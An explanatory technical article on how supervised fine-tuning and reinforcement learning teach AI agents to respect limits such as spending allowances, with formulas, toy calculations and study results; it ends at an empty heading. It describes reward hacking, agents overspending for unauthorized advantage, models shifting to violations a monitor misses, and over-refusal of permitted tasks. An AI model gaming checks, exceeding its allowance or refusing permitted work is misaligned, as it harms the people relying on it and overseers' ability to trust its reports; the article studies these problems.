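# Teaching AI models to respect limits: how broadly reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning generalize

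## How models are taught limits through demonstrations or rewards

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can carry out tasks as an agent when given tools such as a search engine or access to a company's files. The people who assign those tasks usually set limits on how the agent may do the work, such as staying within a budget or leaving the acceptance tests unchanged. Developers train models to respect such limits mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses, or demonstrations, that keep within the limit. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them and deducts points for breaking the limit, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

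No training set can contain every limit that a model will meet in use, so it matters how far supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) each generalize. The hard cases are those where an agent could get more done by exceeding its authority or score better by cheating a test. Few experiments have tried both methods on the same limit. Much of the evidence comes from puzzles or from studies of one method alone, and interpreting it requires some definitions and a fair amount of skepticism about what "SFT versus RL" compares.

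### The two objectives, and two common variants

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with internal weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. For an agent, $y$ is a long chain of tool calls and messages, with the tools' results in between. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change $\theta$, which moves probability from some responses to others.

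SFT needs a collection of prompts, each with a demonstration $y^*$. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a loss, which is the average, over all demonstrations, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives each one. A demonstration with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, so the demonstrations that the model was least likely to produce add the most to the average. The model generates no responses during this training, and the formula has no term for wrong responses. A forbidden response becomes less likely only because the demonstrated one becomes more likely and the probabilities of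 all responses must sum to one.

RL has no reference response. Its objective is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the responses now come from the model itself. Researchers call these responses on-policy data because the current version of the model produces them, whereas demonstrations by people or another model are off-policy. Many developers also limit how far the model drifts from its starting point by subtracting a term for KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), many developers of reasoning models have dropped this term to leave more room for exploration.

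A common RL algorithm in this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm takes each attempt's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. Attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far any single update can go. Because attempts are compared only with each other, a mediocre attempt becomes more likely if the rest of the group did worse. If every attempt earns the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

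Direct preference optimization (DPO) sits between the two methods. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a better one $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, and let $s(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response:

$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For each pair, DPO then minimizes

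$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the starting point holds the model back. The loss falls when the better response gains more probability than the worse one, relative to the starting model. Like SFT, DPO in its standard form works from a fixed dataset, without new attempts during training. Like RL, it pushes some responses down as well as pushing others up. It has one awkward property. Only the gap between the two responses counts, and Lambert describes how training often lowers the probability of both, the worse one just falling further. The missing probability has to go somewhere, and some researchers suspect that it goes to responses the dataset never covered. For a developer teaching a limit, those could include violations that nobody thought to write down.

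### A limit that costs something to keep

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), an agent has a set of computing jobs to finish, which it can run on local machines or send to a paid outside service. In one recorded run, the owner allowed nine requests to the service, and the agent used all nine and finished with a work score of 0.708 out of 1. With a larger allowance on the same jobs, it used seventeen requests and scored 1.000.

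The limit exists only in the instructions, so the software does not block the tenth request. This makes it a behavioral constraint, which limits how the agent may do a task and is distinct from the task's goal. Formally, the constraint permits only a subset of the runs that the software can execute, and pressure to finish does not enlarge that subset. In the test scenarios of *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an imminent deadline likewise makes a task more urgent without changing the agent's permissions. Shen also judges the whole history of a run, not just its final state. Spreading requests over several accounts still uses up the shared allowance, and a billing credit does not erase requests that the agent has already made.

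An unauthorized advantage is a gain in score or output that an agent can get only by breaking a behavioral constraint. Shen constructs tasks where such an advantage provably exists, meaning the best score among runs that break the constraint is higher than the best score among runs that respect it. The basic goal must also be achievable within the constraint, so respecting the limit reduces the agent's output but never makes the job impossible. If the best possible score with nine requests is 0.708, the advantage of exceeding the request limit in the example is 0.292.

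The eight extra requests would produce real work and the score would be accurate, but the agent would lack permission to make them. Reward hacking, by contrast, means earning reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, an agent asked to repair software might select an old passing test report, which would raise its score while the software was still broken. Shen calls both behaviors shortcuts, but checking the quality of the finished work would expose the false report and miss the unauthorized requests.

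The RL remedy is a reward penalty, an amount that the developer subtracts from the score of any attempt that breaks the limit:

$$R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda I(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $I$ is 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. $\lambda$ has to be larger than the unauthorized advantage for the best compliant run to score higher than the best violating one. Shen sets $\lambda$ to 1.

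Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at the nine-request task, two that stop at nine requests and two that run on to seventeen, and the score equals the work done. The average score is 0.854. The overspending runs score above it, so training makes overspending more likely. A penalty of 1 lowers the overspending runs to zero and the average to 0.354, so the compliant runs now score above average. But if all four attempts had overspent to the same extent, the penalty would have lowered every score equally and changed nothing. The model therefore has to comply at least some of the time before this kind of penalty can teach it anything, whereas a demonstration can show it a run it would never have found by itself.

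### How far a lesson carries

A model that stops at nine requests on its training tasks may have learned to respect allowances, to stop at nine whatever the allowance, or just to use the outside service sparingly. Only tests on unfamiliar cases can distinguish these possibilities, and it matters how those cases differ from the training cases. The usual term, out-of-distribution (OOD), means only that they differ in some way. The table lists five degrees of difference, from near to far.

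| What changes | In the running example |
|---|---|
| New instance | Other jobs and other machine capacities, under the same rule in the same words |
| New wording | The work order expresses the same allowance in different language |
| Changed rule | Each account has its own allowance, and the agent may not shift unused requests between accounts |
| New tool or mechanism | The limit no longer concerns requests: the agent must publish a test report that matches the current version of the software |
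| New domain | The work itself is unfamiliar, for instance a prediction contest in which the agent must not look at the test answers |

The steps are not evenly spaced, and their order is not strict. An allowance for warehouse deliveries, with every tool renamed, may be closer to the training cases than a new kind of limit in a familiar office. How difficult a task is also differs from how far it is from the training cases. Lin and colleagues train models on a box-pushing puzzle with a six-by-six grid and one box, then test them with renamed commands, a larger grid or a second box. A model that fails with the renamed commands has probably not taken in the new instructions, but one that fails on the larger grid may just be bad at larger grids. Tests of learned limits are ambiguous in the same way whenever the new task is also harder.

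### What a low violation rate leaves out

Training against violations can easily produce over-avoidance, in which a model gives up permitted actions because they resemble forbidden ones. For example, an agent that never contacts the paid service will never exceed its allowance. Its violation rate, the share of attempts in which it breaks the constraint, is zero, but the agent is not very useful. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier chatbot tests in which safety training led models to refuse harmless requests.

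In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured how large the problem is in agents, using 1,000 families of matched tasks on shared tools and workflows. Each family includes one task that looks risky but is fully authorized and one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted ones. A version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B without the usual safety restrictions avoided unsafe actions in 66.4% of the forbidden tasks and completed 90.2% of the permitted ones.

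Safety and usefulness do not trade off at a fixed rate. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, matched GPT-5.5's 99.5% safety rate and completed 58.7% of the permitted tasks, about twice as many. The small model SmolLM3-3B completed only 4.6% of the permitted tasks and stayed safe in 78.7% of the forbidden ones, probably in large part because it could not do them. Yang and colleagues therefore count a failure as over-refusal only if a safe next step toward the goal existed and the agent refused, stopped or steered around it. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) also distinguishes over-refusal from a refusal that a policy or an approval requirement justifies.

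For the running example, a fair test runs the same jobs twice, once with the small allowance and once with the large one. The agent should stop at nine in the first case and go past nine in the second. Shen pairs tasks in this way and records both the real work done and the violations.

Readers also need to know which breaches a rate counts to interpret it. One rate in Shen includes every run with a breach at any point. Another includes only breaches that earned more than any compliant run could have. A run in which the model makes more requests than allowed but gains nothing from them counts toward the first rate but not the second.

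### What else differs when SFT meets RL

Experiments that compare SFT with RL usually change the source of the data as well as the choice between imitation and reward, because RL trains on the model's own attempts and SFT usually trains on someone else's responses. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reviews several studies that attribute the gap between the methods to this difference in data. Rejection sampling is one way to separate the two factors. The model generates several attempts, a scorer picks the best ones, and the model then trains on them with ordinary SFT, so it imitates its own work.

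Another difference is whether training includes violations. A typical SFT dataset contains only good examples, while RL with a penalty also trains the model away from bad attempts. Lambert describes an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal on how much of its old ability a model keeps while it learns a new task. The experiment varied the data source and the use of negative examples separately. The data source explained the whole gap between SFT and RL, and the negative examples had no discernible effect. It is far from clear that this result holds for limits, because a penalized violation is a negative example and may carry information about the limit that good examples alone do not.

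Lin and colleagues reexamined the well-known finding that RL carries over to changed rules while SFT does not, and attribute much of SFT's failure to training prompts that never changed. If every training prompt states the same rule, such as an allowance of nine, a model can ignore it without doing worse in training.

Some demonstrations contain only the final answer or action, and others also show the reasoning that led to it. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning demonstrations from a model they had first trained with RL, keeping only the correct responses. Models trained on these demonstrations learn by SFT, but part of what they imitate is a product of RL, so their success cannot be credited to demonstrations alone.

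Differences that seem to come from the training method can come from the choice of examples. GRPO learns little from tasks that the model always or never solves, so it learns mostly from those of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tested SFT on a similar selection, using a seven-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. SFT on medium-difficulty examples alone beat GRPO by 0.93% in average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and SFT on easy and medium examples together beat it by 2.62%. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) adds that a larger set of demonstrations contains more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. If a developer compares SFT on a thousand demonstrations of thrifty agents with a long RL run, the result may therefore reflect those particular demonstrations more than the difference between SFT and RL.

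## What a demonstration and a penalty each change in a model

Suppose an agent can respond to a prompt by solving the task honestly, taking a shortcut that the developer penalizes, or taking a shortcut that the penalty misses. Demonstrations and rewards differ in how they change how likely the agent is to choose each option.

### One prompt and three options

The model assigns each option a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the honest solution has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5, the penalized shortcut has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0, and the unpenalized shortcut has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. The mean reward is then 0.35.

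RL changes each logit $z_k$ in proportion to its effect on the mean reward $\bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$. A small rise in $z_k$ increases $p_k$ at the rate $p_k(1-p_k)$ and decreases every other $p_i$ at the rate $p_i p_k$. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_k} = p_k r_k - p_k \sum_i p_i r_i = p_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

SFT on a demonstration of the honest solution increases that solution's log-probability. The gradient of this log-probability with respect to each option's logit is $1 - p_k$ for the demonstrated option and $-p_k$ for every other option, where $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to option $k$. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) derive the same two expressions for a simple classifier in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*.

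| Option | Probability | Reward | Push from RL | Push from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.075 | +0.5 |
| Penalized shortcut | 0.4 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.4 |
| Unpenalized shortcut | 0.1 | 1 | +0.065 | −0.1 |

The demonstration makes both shortcuts less likely, and it would do the same to a second, equally honest solution. RL distinguishes between options by their reward, so it raises the probability of the unpenalized shortcut almost as much as that of the honest solution, although the model picks that shortcut only a fifth as often.

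Repeating the RL update with a step size of 1 gives the following path.

| Updates | Honest | Penalized shortcut | Unpenalized shortcut | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 17 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The honest solution becomes more likely until the mean reward passes its own reward of 0.5, and then RL makes it less likely. The unpenalized shortcut has the highest reward of the three, so its probability approaches 1 if training continues. The violation rate that the developer can see falls from 40% to 2%, but the true rate, which counts both shortcuts, falls from 50% to 33% and then climbs to 91%. Only training runs in which a penalty missed some violations can show how often real models follow this path.

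Repeated demonstrations would instead raise the probability of the honest solution close to 1. This comparison is unfair to RL, because the example uses a faulty reward for RL but a correct demonstration for SFT. If the penalty also reduced the second shortcut's reward to 0, RL would also lead to the honest solution.

The factor $p_k$ also makes the push on rare shortcuts small. A shortcut with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 0 receives a push of only −0.00035 from the penalty, and the demonstration does little better, with a push of −0.001. Real training also works from samples, and a group of eight attempts has a 99.2% chance of not including that shortcut, in which case it receives no penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the same problem for old abilities, where a batch of the model's own attempts may contain no examples of a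 behavior once it becomes rare, and training can no longer preserve it.

### Where a penalty sends the probability

Probabilities sum to one, so whatever a penalty removes from one response goes to others. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that when training penalizes a sampled response, the logit of that response falls and every other logit rises in proportion to the probability its option already had. In the three-option example, penalizing an attempt at the penalized shortcut changes the logits by −0.6 for that shortcut, +0.5 for the honest solution and +0.1 for the unpenalized shortcut, up to a common factor.

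Softmax then widens the difference, because the same rise in a logit adds more probability to a common option than to a rare one. For a small step, about 97% of the lost probability goes to the honest solution. But if the honest solution had started at 0.1 and the unpenalized shortcut at 0.5, that 97% would have gone to the shortcut. A penalty makes the penalized behavior less likely, but the model's existing habits largely determine what it does instead. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) adds that stronger penalties concentrate probability further on alternatives that were already likely.

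A model's existing habits can be good enough that it improves from penalties alone. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, with eight attempts per problem, and in one condition they only penalized wrong attempts. Accuracy on a standard math test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.3% for GRPO, which uses both right and wrong attempts, and 74.1% for training on only the correct ones. The model trained on wrong attempts also kept its variety. Given 256 tries per problem, it solved 96.9% of the problems at least once, the same as before training, while the model trained on correct attempts solved 91.2%. Penalties also stop changing the model once it stops making errors, which protects what it already does well.

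Expecting the same from a penalty on violations would be risky. In the math experiment, a checker tested every final answer, so a model that replaced one wrong answer with another lost reward again. But if a developer penalizes only the violations that a monitor recognizes, a model can avoid the penalty by switching to violations the monitor misses.

Pushing down a response that is already very unlikely mostly shifts probability from the other responses to the most likely one. Take four options with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and push down the last one with a full-strength step of size 1. The probabilities become roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.07 and 0.0002. The most likely option gains 0.08, nearly all of it from the two middle options, since the last one started with only 0.001. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated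 DPO* (2026) reproduces it in ordinary logistic regression, so it isn't specific to language models. RL with fresh attempts rarely samples such an unlikely response, so it rarely pushes one down. DPO can do so repeatedly, because the rejected response stays in the dataset however unlikely it becomes.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for DPO's tendency to make even the preferred response less likely. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" across ten runs fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

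The explanation lies in how a model computes a word's logit, which is the dot product of the word's vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose, as a simplification, that vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for plainness, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, −1) and "Yes" at (−1, 1.5). Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels the negation and leaves (0, 2), so training pushes only toward plainness. A small step in that direction raises the logit of "No" by 2 units and that of "Yes" by 3. Once "Never" has become rare enough, "No" loses probability to "Yes" even though its logit is still rising.

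Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to unsafe requests, then used DPO to favor refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out requests. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representation, the refusal rate rose.

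This suggests teaching a limit by pairing a compliant run with a violating one. If both runs comply but differ in style, DPO may cancel out the compliance they share. The responses in this experiment came from the models being trained, at least as they were at the start of training, so on-policy data does not by itself prevent the problem.

### From one prompt to another

The three-option example has only one prompt, so it cannot show whether what a model learns carries over to new situations. A model that stored separate logits for every prompt would learn each case in isolation, because learning carries over through parameters that several prompts share.

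In the classifier that Liang and colleagues study, a vector $x$ represents each prompt, and training multiplies each push by $x$ before adding it to the weights. The effect on a new prompt $x'$ is therefore the original push times the dot product of $x$ and $x'$. If the dot product is 0.8, a push of −0.4 on a shortcut becomes −0.32 on the new prompt. If it is zero, the push has no effect on the new prompt, and if it is negative, the push makes the shortcut more likely.

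For a neural network, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of how to stop models refusing harmless requests, gives the corresponding approximation for one small training step, applied to the first token of a response:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the slope of the loss on the training example, which is the push from the first table with its sign reversed. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the two prompts are linked through shared parameters, and $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. The three-option example gives $\mathcal{G}$ but no information about $\mathcal{K}$.

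A developer cannot work out $\mathcal{K}$ by reading the prompts, so whether a learned limit generalizes has to be measured. Two tasks about spending allowances may be closely linked inside the model, while a spending allowance and a rule about test reports may hardly be linked at all. Through the same links, a penalty on forbidden actions can also discourage permitted actions that resemble them, which is one cause of over-avoidance. For an agent, $\mathcal{K}$ will also usually differ between SFT and RL, because $x$ includes everything the agent has done so far in the task. RL trains on situations the agent reached itself, while SFT trains on those the demonstrator reached.

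### Why RL stays close to the starting model

The best-known explanation of RL's advantage concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. SFT and RL used the same prompts, so they did not differ in prompt variety, a rival explanation for SFT's failures under changed rules. The researchers took the math and chemistry demonstrations from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and kept only those with correct final answers. For the language models, RL used GRPO with no KL term and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

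The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT could match RL's accuracy on the new task only by losing much of the model's earlier ability, most of all in math.

Shenfeld and colleagues then found that the best predictor of forgetting they tested, whatever the training method, was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on the new task. They established this mainly in a toy experiment. A small network learned to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any even digit accepted as a label for an even image. The researchers measured forgetting on images of clothing that the network had also learned to classify. A curve based on KL divergence alone explained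 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained 34% to 58%.

For the language models, R² was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship, but the higher figure is more widely cited. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert gives only the 0.96 and doesn't mention that it comes from the toy network.

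Two proofs by Shenfeld and colleagues help explain why RL stays close to the starting model. The first shows that drawing responses from the starting model and keeping only those that earn a reward of 1 produces the closest distribution to that model, in KL divergence, among all those that always succeed. The second shows that RL with a success-or-failure reward converges to the closest successful policy under certain conditions, though they acknowledge that neural networks generally do not meet these conditions. SFT moves the model toward the demonstrations, which may be far from where it started.

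The policy closest to the starting model can still violate the limit, as a small change to the three-option example shows. If the honest solution and the unpenalized shortcut both earn a reward of 1, the closest policy that always earns full reward drops the penalized shortcut and keeps the other two in their old proportions, 0.83 honest and 0.17 shortcut. Its KL divergence from the starting point is 0.51. A policy that is always honest has a divergence of 0.69, so a preference for nearby solutions favors the policy that still sometimes takes the shortcut. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in its own theoretical model, where RL strengthens every strategy that earned reward in training and SFT strengthens only the demonstrated ones. This is an advantage for RL in math, where many solutions are valid. When the penalty for breaking a limit is incomplete, however,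 the strategies that remain include violations.

### Reward or on-policy data

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on language models in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with one to eight billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on. The SFT demonstrations came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table lists the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that does not compare attempts within a group.

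| Trained on | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot far less than SFT, so GRPO's comparison of answers within a group can't be what protects old abilities. Removing the KL term from GRPO also made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following.

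Chen and colleagues found a much weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, or 0.27 when squared to put it on roughly the same scale as the figures from *RL's Razor*. RL had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but the relationship did not hold between different kinds of SFT. When a small Qwen model was trained on general knowledge, imitating the 70-billion-parameter model produced three times the divergence of imitating its own earlier answers (9.2 against 3.0), but slightly less forgetting (11.9 points against 14.0).

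Other studies also suggest that distance doesn't fully explain forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its old ability than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which measures drift differently, compares two models that had moved almost exactly the same distance. In its "stress" setting, the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the model trained on its own attempts with guidance from the "stress" teacher retained 95%. KL divergence looks like a useful warning sign, but the source of the training data seems to matter more.

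Several experiments kept the imitation and changed only the data:

- In the toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the starting network. SFT on those labels forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL.
- Chen and colleagues trained models by SFT on responses collected during an RL run. These models gained slightly less than the RL models and forgot only slightly more.
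- They also had the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the data and imitate the correct ones. It matched ordinary SFT on the trained task with little or no forgetting. Responses written once, before training began, did not have this effect.

On Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry task, a version of RL that learned only from correct attempts behaved much like GRPO, which also learns from incorrect ones. Negative examples had no visible effect there, which fits this pattern.

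On-policy data explains most of the difference in forgetting. Two papers offer plausible reasons why training a model on demonstrations it didn't write causes forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the forgetting to tokens where the model was confident of one continuation and the demonstration had another. Ignoring those tokens during SFT nearly eliminated it. Liang and colleagues prove that, in their classifier, imitating a teacher's style can cause errors on an old task even when every demonstration is correct. A teacher's preference for "four" over "4" is enough to cause these errors, although they disappear if training continues long enough.

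These results still depend on a reward, because in both studies a scorer selected which of the model's own responses to imitate. Without the scorer, the model would imitate all of its responses, including the mistakes. If the scorer fails to detect a shortcut, training the model to imitate the selected responses preserves that shortcut. In the three-option example, keeping every attempt with a reward above zero would leave a training set in which one response in six is a violation.

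RL does not always protect a model from forgetting. Chen and colleagues simulated training with simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and found that RL also caused forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did. The same might happen in a real model if a limit requires very unfamiliar behavior.

### Keeping old abilities and extending a new limit

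A training method that causes less forgetting doesn't necessarily generalize a limit further. A forgetting test checks whether the model can still do tasks it could do before training, while a test of a learned limit checks whether it now follows the rule in cases where it would have broken it before. A method that changed nothing outside its training cases would get a perfect score on the first test and fail the second completely.

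Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* trained a model to respect a limit and then looked for violations in situations that training didn't cover. The implications of their results for that question may depend on how the starting model behaves. Staying close to a model that tends to respect allowances, and exceeds them only in certain situations, preserves a good habit. But if the model exceeds them almost everywhere, staying close may preserve that behavior wherever training did not reach.

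The evidence is more direct on whether a limit survives later training. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on tasks that included two safety tests, and their models had already had safety training. Their results give developers some reason to use RL, or SFT on the model's own recent responses, when they teach an unrelated skill to a model that has already learned a limit. Deciding which method to use to teach the limit in the first place requires separate tests on changed rules and unfamiliar violations.

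## Tests with card games, navigation and puzzles when the rules change

The best-known evidence that RL copes with changed rules better than SFT comes from a card game and a navigation task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model under one version of each task's rules and tested it under another, with the new rule written in the prompt. Neither task requires the model to give up anything to respect a limit, so the results are only indirect evidence about limits. They do test whether a model still uses the rule in its prompt after training, which respecting a limit depends on.

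### A card game and a walk through New York

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contains at least one of them. For example, if the hand is an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 is a solution under the training rule. In the test the king counts as 13, so that equation is illegal and the model needs something like (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24. It has to read the new values and calculate with card values above 10, which the training hands never required.

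In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through a city, such as turning to face north and walking until a certain hotel is on the right. At each point it chooses to turn, go forward or stop. The training prompts name turns by eight compass directions, while the test prompts use left, right, slightly left and slightly right. The model trains on 1,000 routes in New York City. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

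Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that handles text and images. They first trained it with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with either more SFT on expert answers or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The RL algorithm was PPO, which is older than GRPO and related to it. A program called a verifier checked each answer and returned a score and a short message. The model could then try again, up to five times per hand in the card game. A correct equation earned 5 points. An equation with the right numbers but the wrong total lost 1 point, and one with numbers that were not on the cards lost 2.

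The table gives the results under the new rules. The card figures are the share of hands solved within the permitted attempts, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps that matched the expert route.

| Task under the new rule | Shared start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
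| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

### Most of the gap is SFT's loss

RL improved on the starting model in all four tests, but the gains were modest. In the text card game, RL finished 11.6 percentage points ahead of SFT, but 8.1 of those points came from SFT making the model worse, and the model still failed 85% of the hands after RL. In text navigation, SFT's decline accounts for 79.5 points of RL's 90.5-point lead. The starting model, which had already been through some SFT, got four in five navigation steps right under the new rule, but after further SFT on compass directions it got almost none right. The experiment is much stronger evidence that prolonged SFT on a single rule does damage than that RL teaches a model to handle new rules.

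Scoring single steps also makes navigation look easier than it is. If errors were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time, and the starting model would do so about 12% of the time. Chu and colleagues report that, in the version with images, models trained with either method completed at most 1% of routes under the new rule.

RL's gain in the card game grew with the number of attempts the model had per hand. For the same total computation, success under the new rule rose by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. Each SFT example in the main experiments contained a single correct answer, with no verifier messages or second tries, so the test format was closer to what the RL model had practiced.

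Chu and colleagues checked this by running SFT on examples whose prompts included earlier mistakes and the verifier's replies. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself and not from its data. That conclusion is too strong, because nothing in the description of the check suggests that the examples varied the face-card rule as well as the mistakes.

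The card test's wording may also be flawed. In the new-rule prompts printed in the paper's appendix, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, but in the answer template a few lines later they count as 10. If the experiments used the prompts as printed, a model that wrote 10 was following one of two conflicting instructions, which partly explains the low scores for all three models.

RL looks considerably better when the rule stays the same and only the surroundings change. Chu and colleagues trained on black suits and tested on red ones. RL raised success from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. They also trained on New York routes and tested on a benchmark of 18 routes in nine cities. The starting model completed 3 routes, the RL model 14 and the SFT model 2. In both tests, most of the gap between RL and SFT comes from RL's improvement. The card result needs some caution because SFT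 never properly learned the image version of the game, staying below about 30% on the training rule across ten further settings. Still, a developer who wants a model to apply one fixed limit in unfamiliar offices might find the navigation result more encouraging than the results with changed rules.

### Why RL needed SFT first, and when it failed

When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original Llama model, every run failed. The model produced long, unstructured responses. In one response, it started writing a Python program to search all combinations of the cards and ran out of space. The verifier could not find an equation to score, so RL had no successes to reinforce. A short round of SFT fixed this by teaching the model the answer format. Stronger starting models may not need it, and Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained a reasoning model by RL without SFT first.

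Too much SFT also reduced a navigation model's accuracy on left-and-right commands to below 1%, and further training with RL on compass directions did not restore it. In one test, the prompt listed left, right, slightly left and slightly right as the only turns, but the model answered with "northwest".

RL had little chance of repairing this. It can only correct a habit that lowers the reward somewhere in training, and ignoring the list of permitted commands never did, because the correct command was always a compass direction. RL did better from the less heavily trained checkpoint, which could still read the list. That result fits the idea that RL stays close to its starting model. The order and length of training therefore matter to developers, since adding RL after a long round of SFT on demonstrations with one fixed limit may not restore the model's attention to other limits.

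### The frozen-prompt hypothesis

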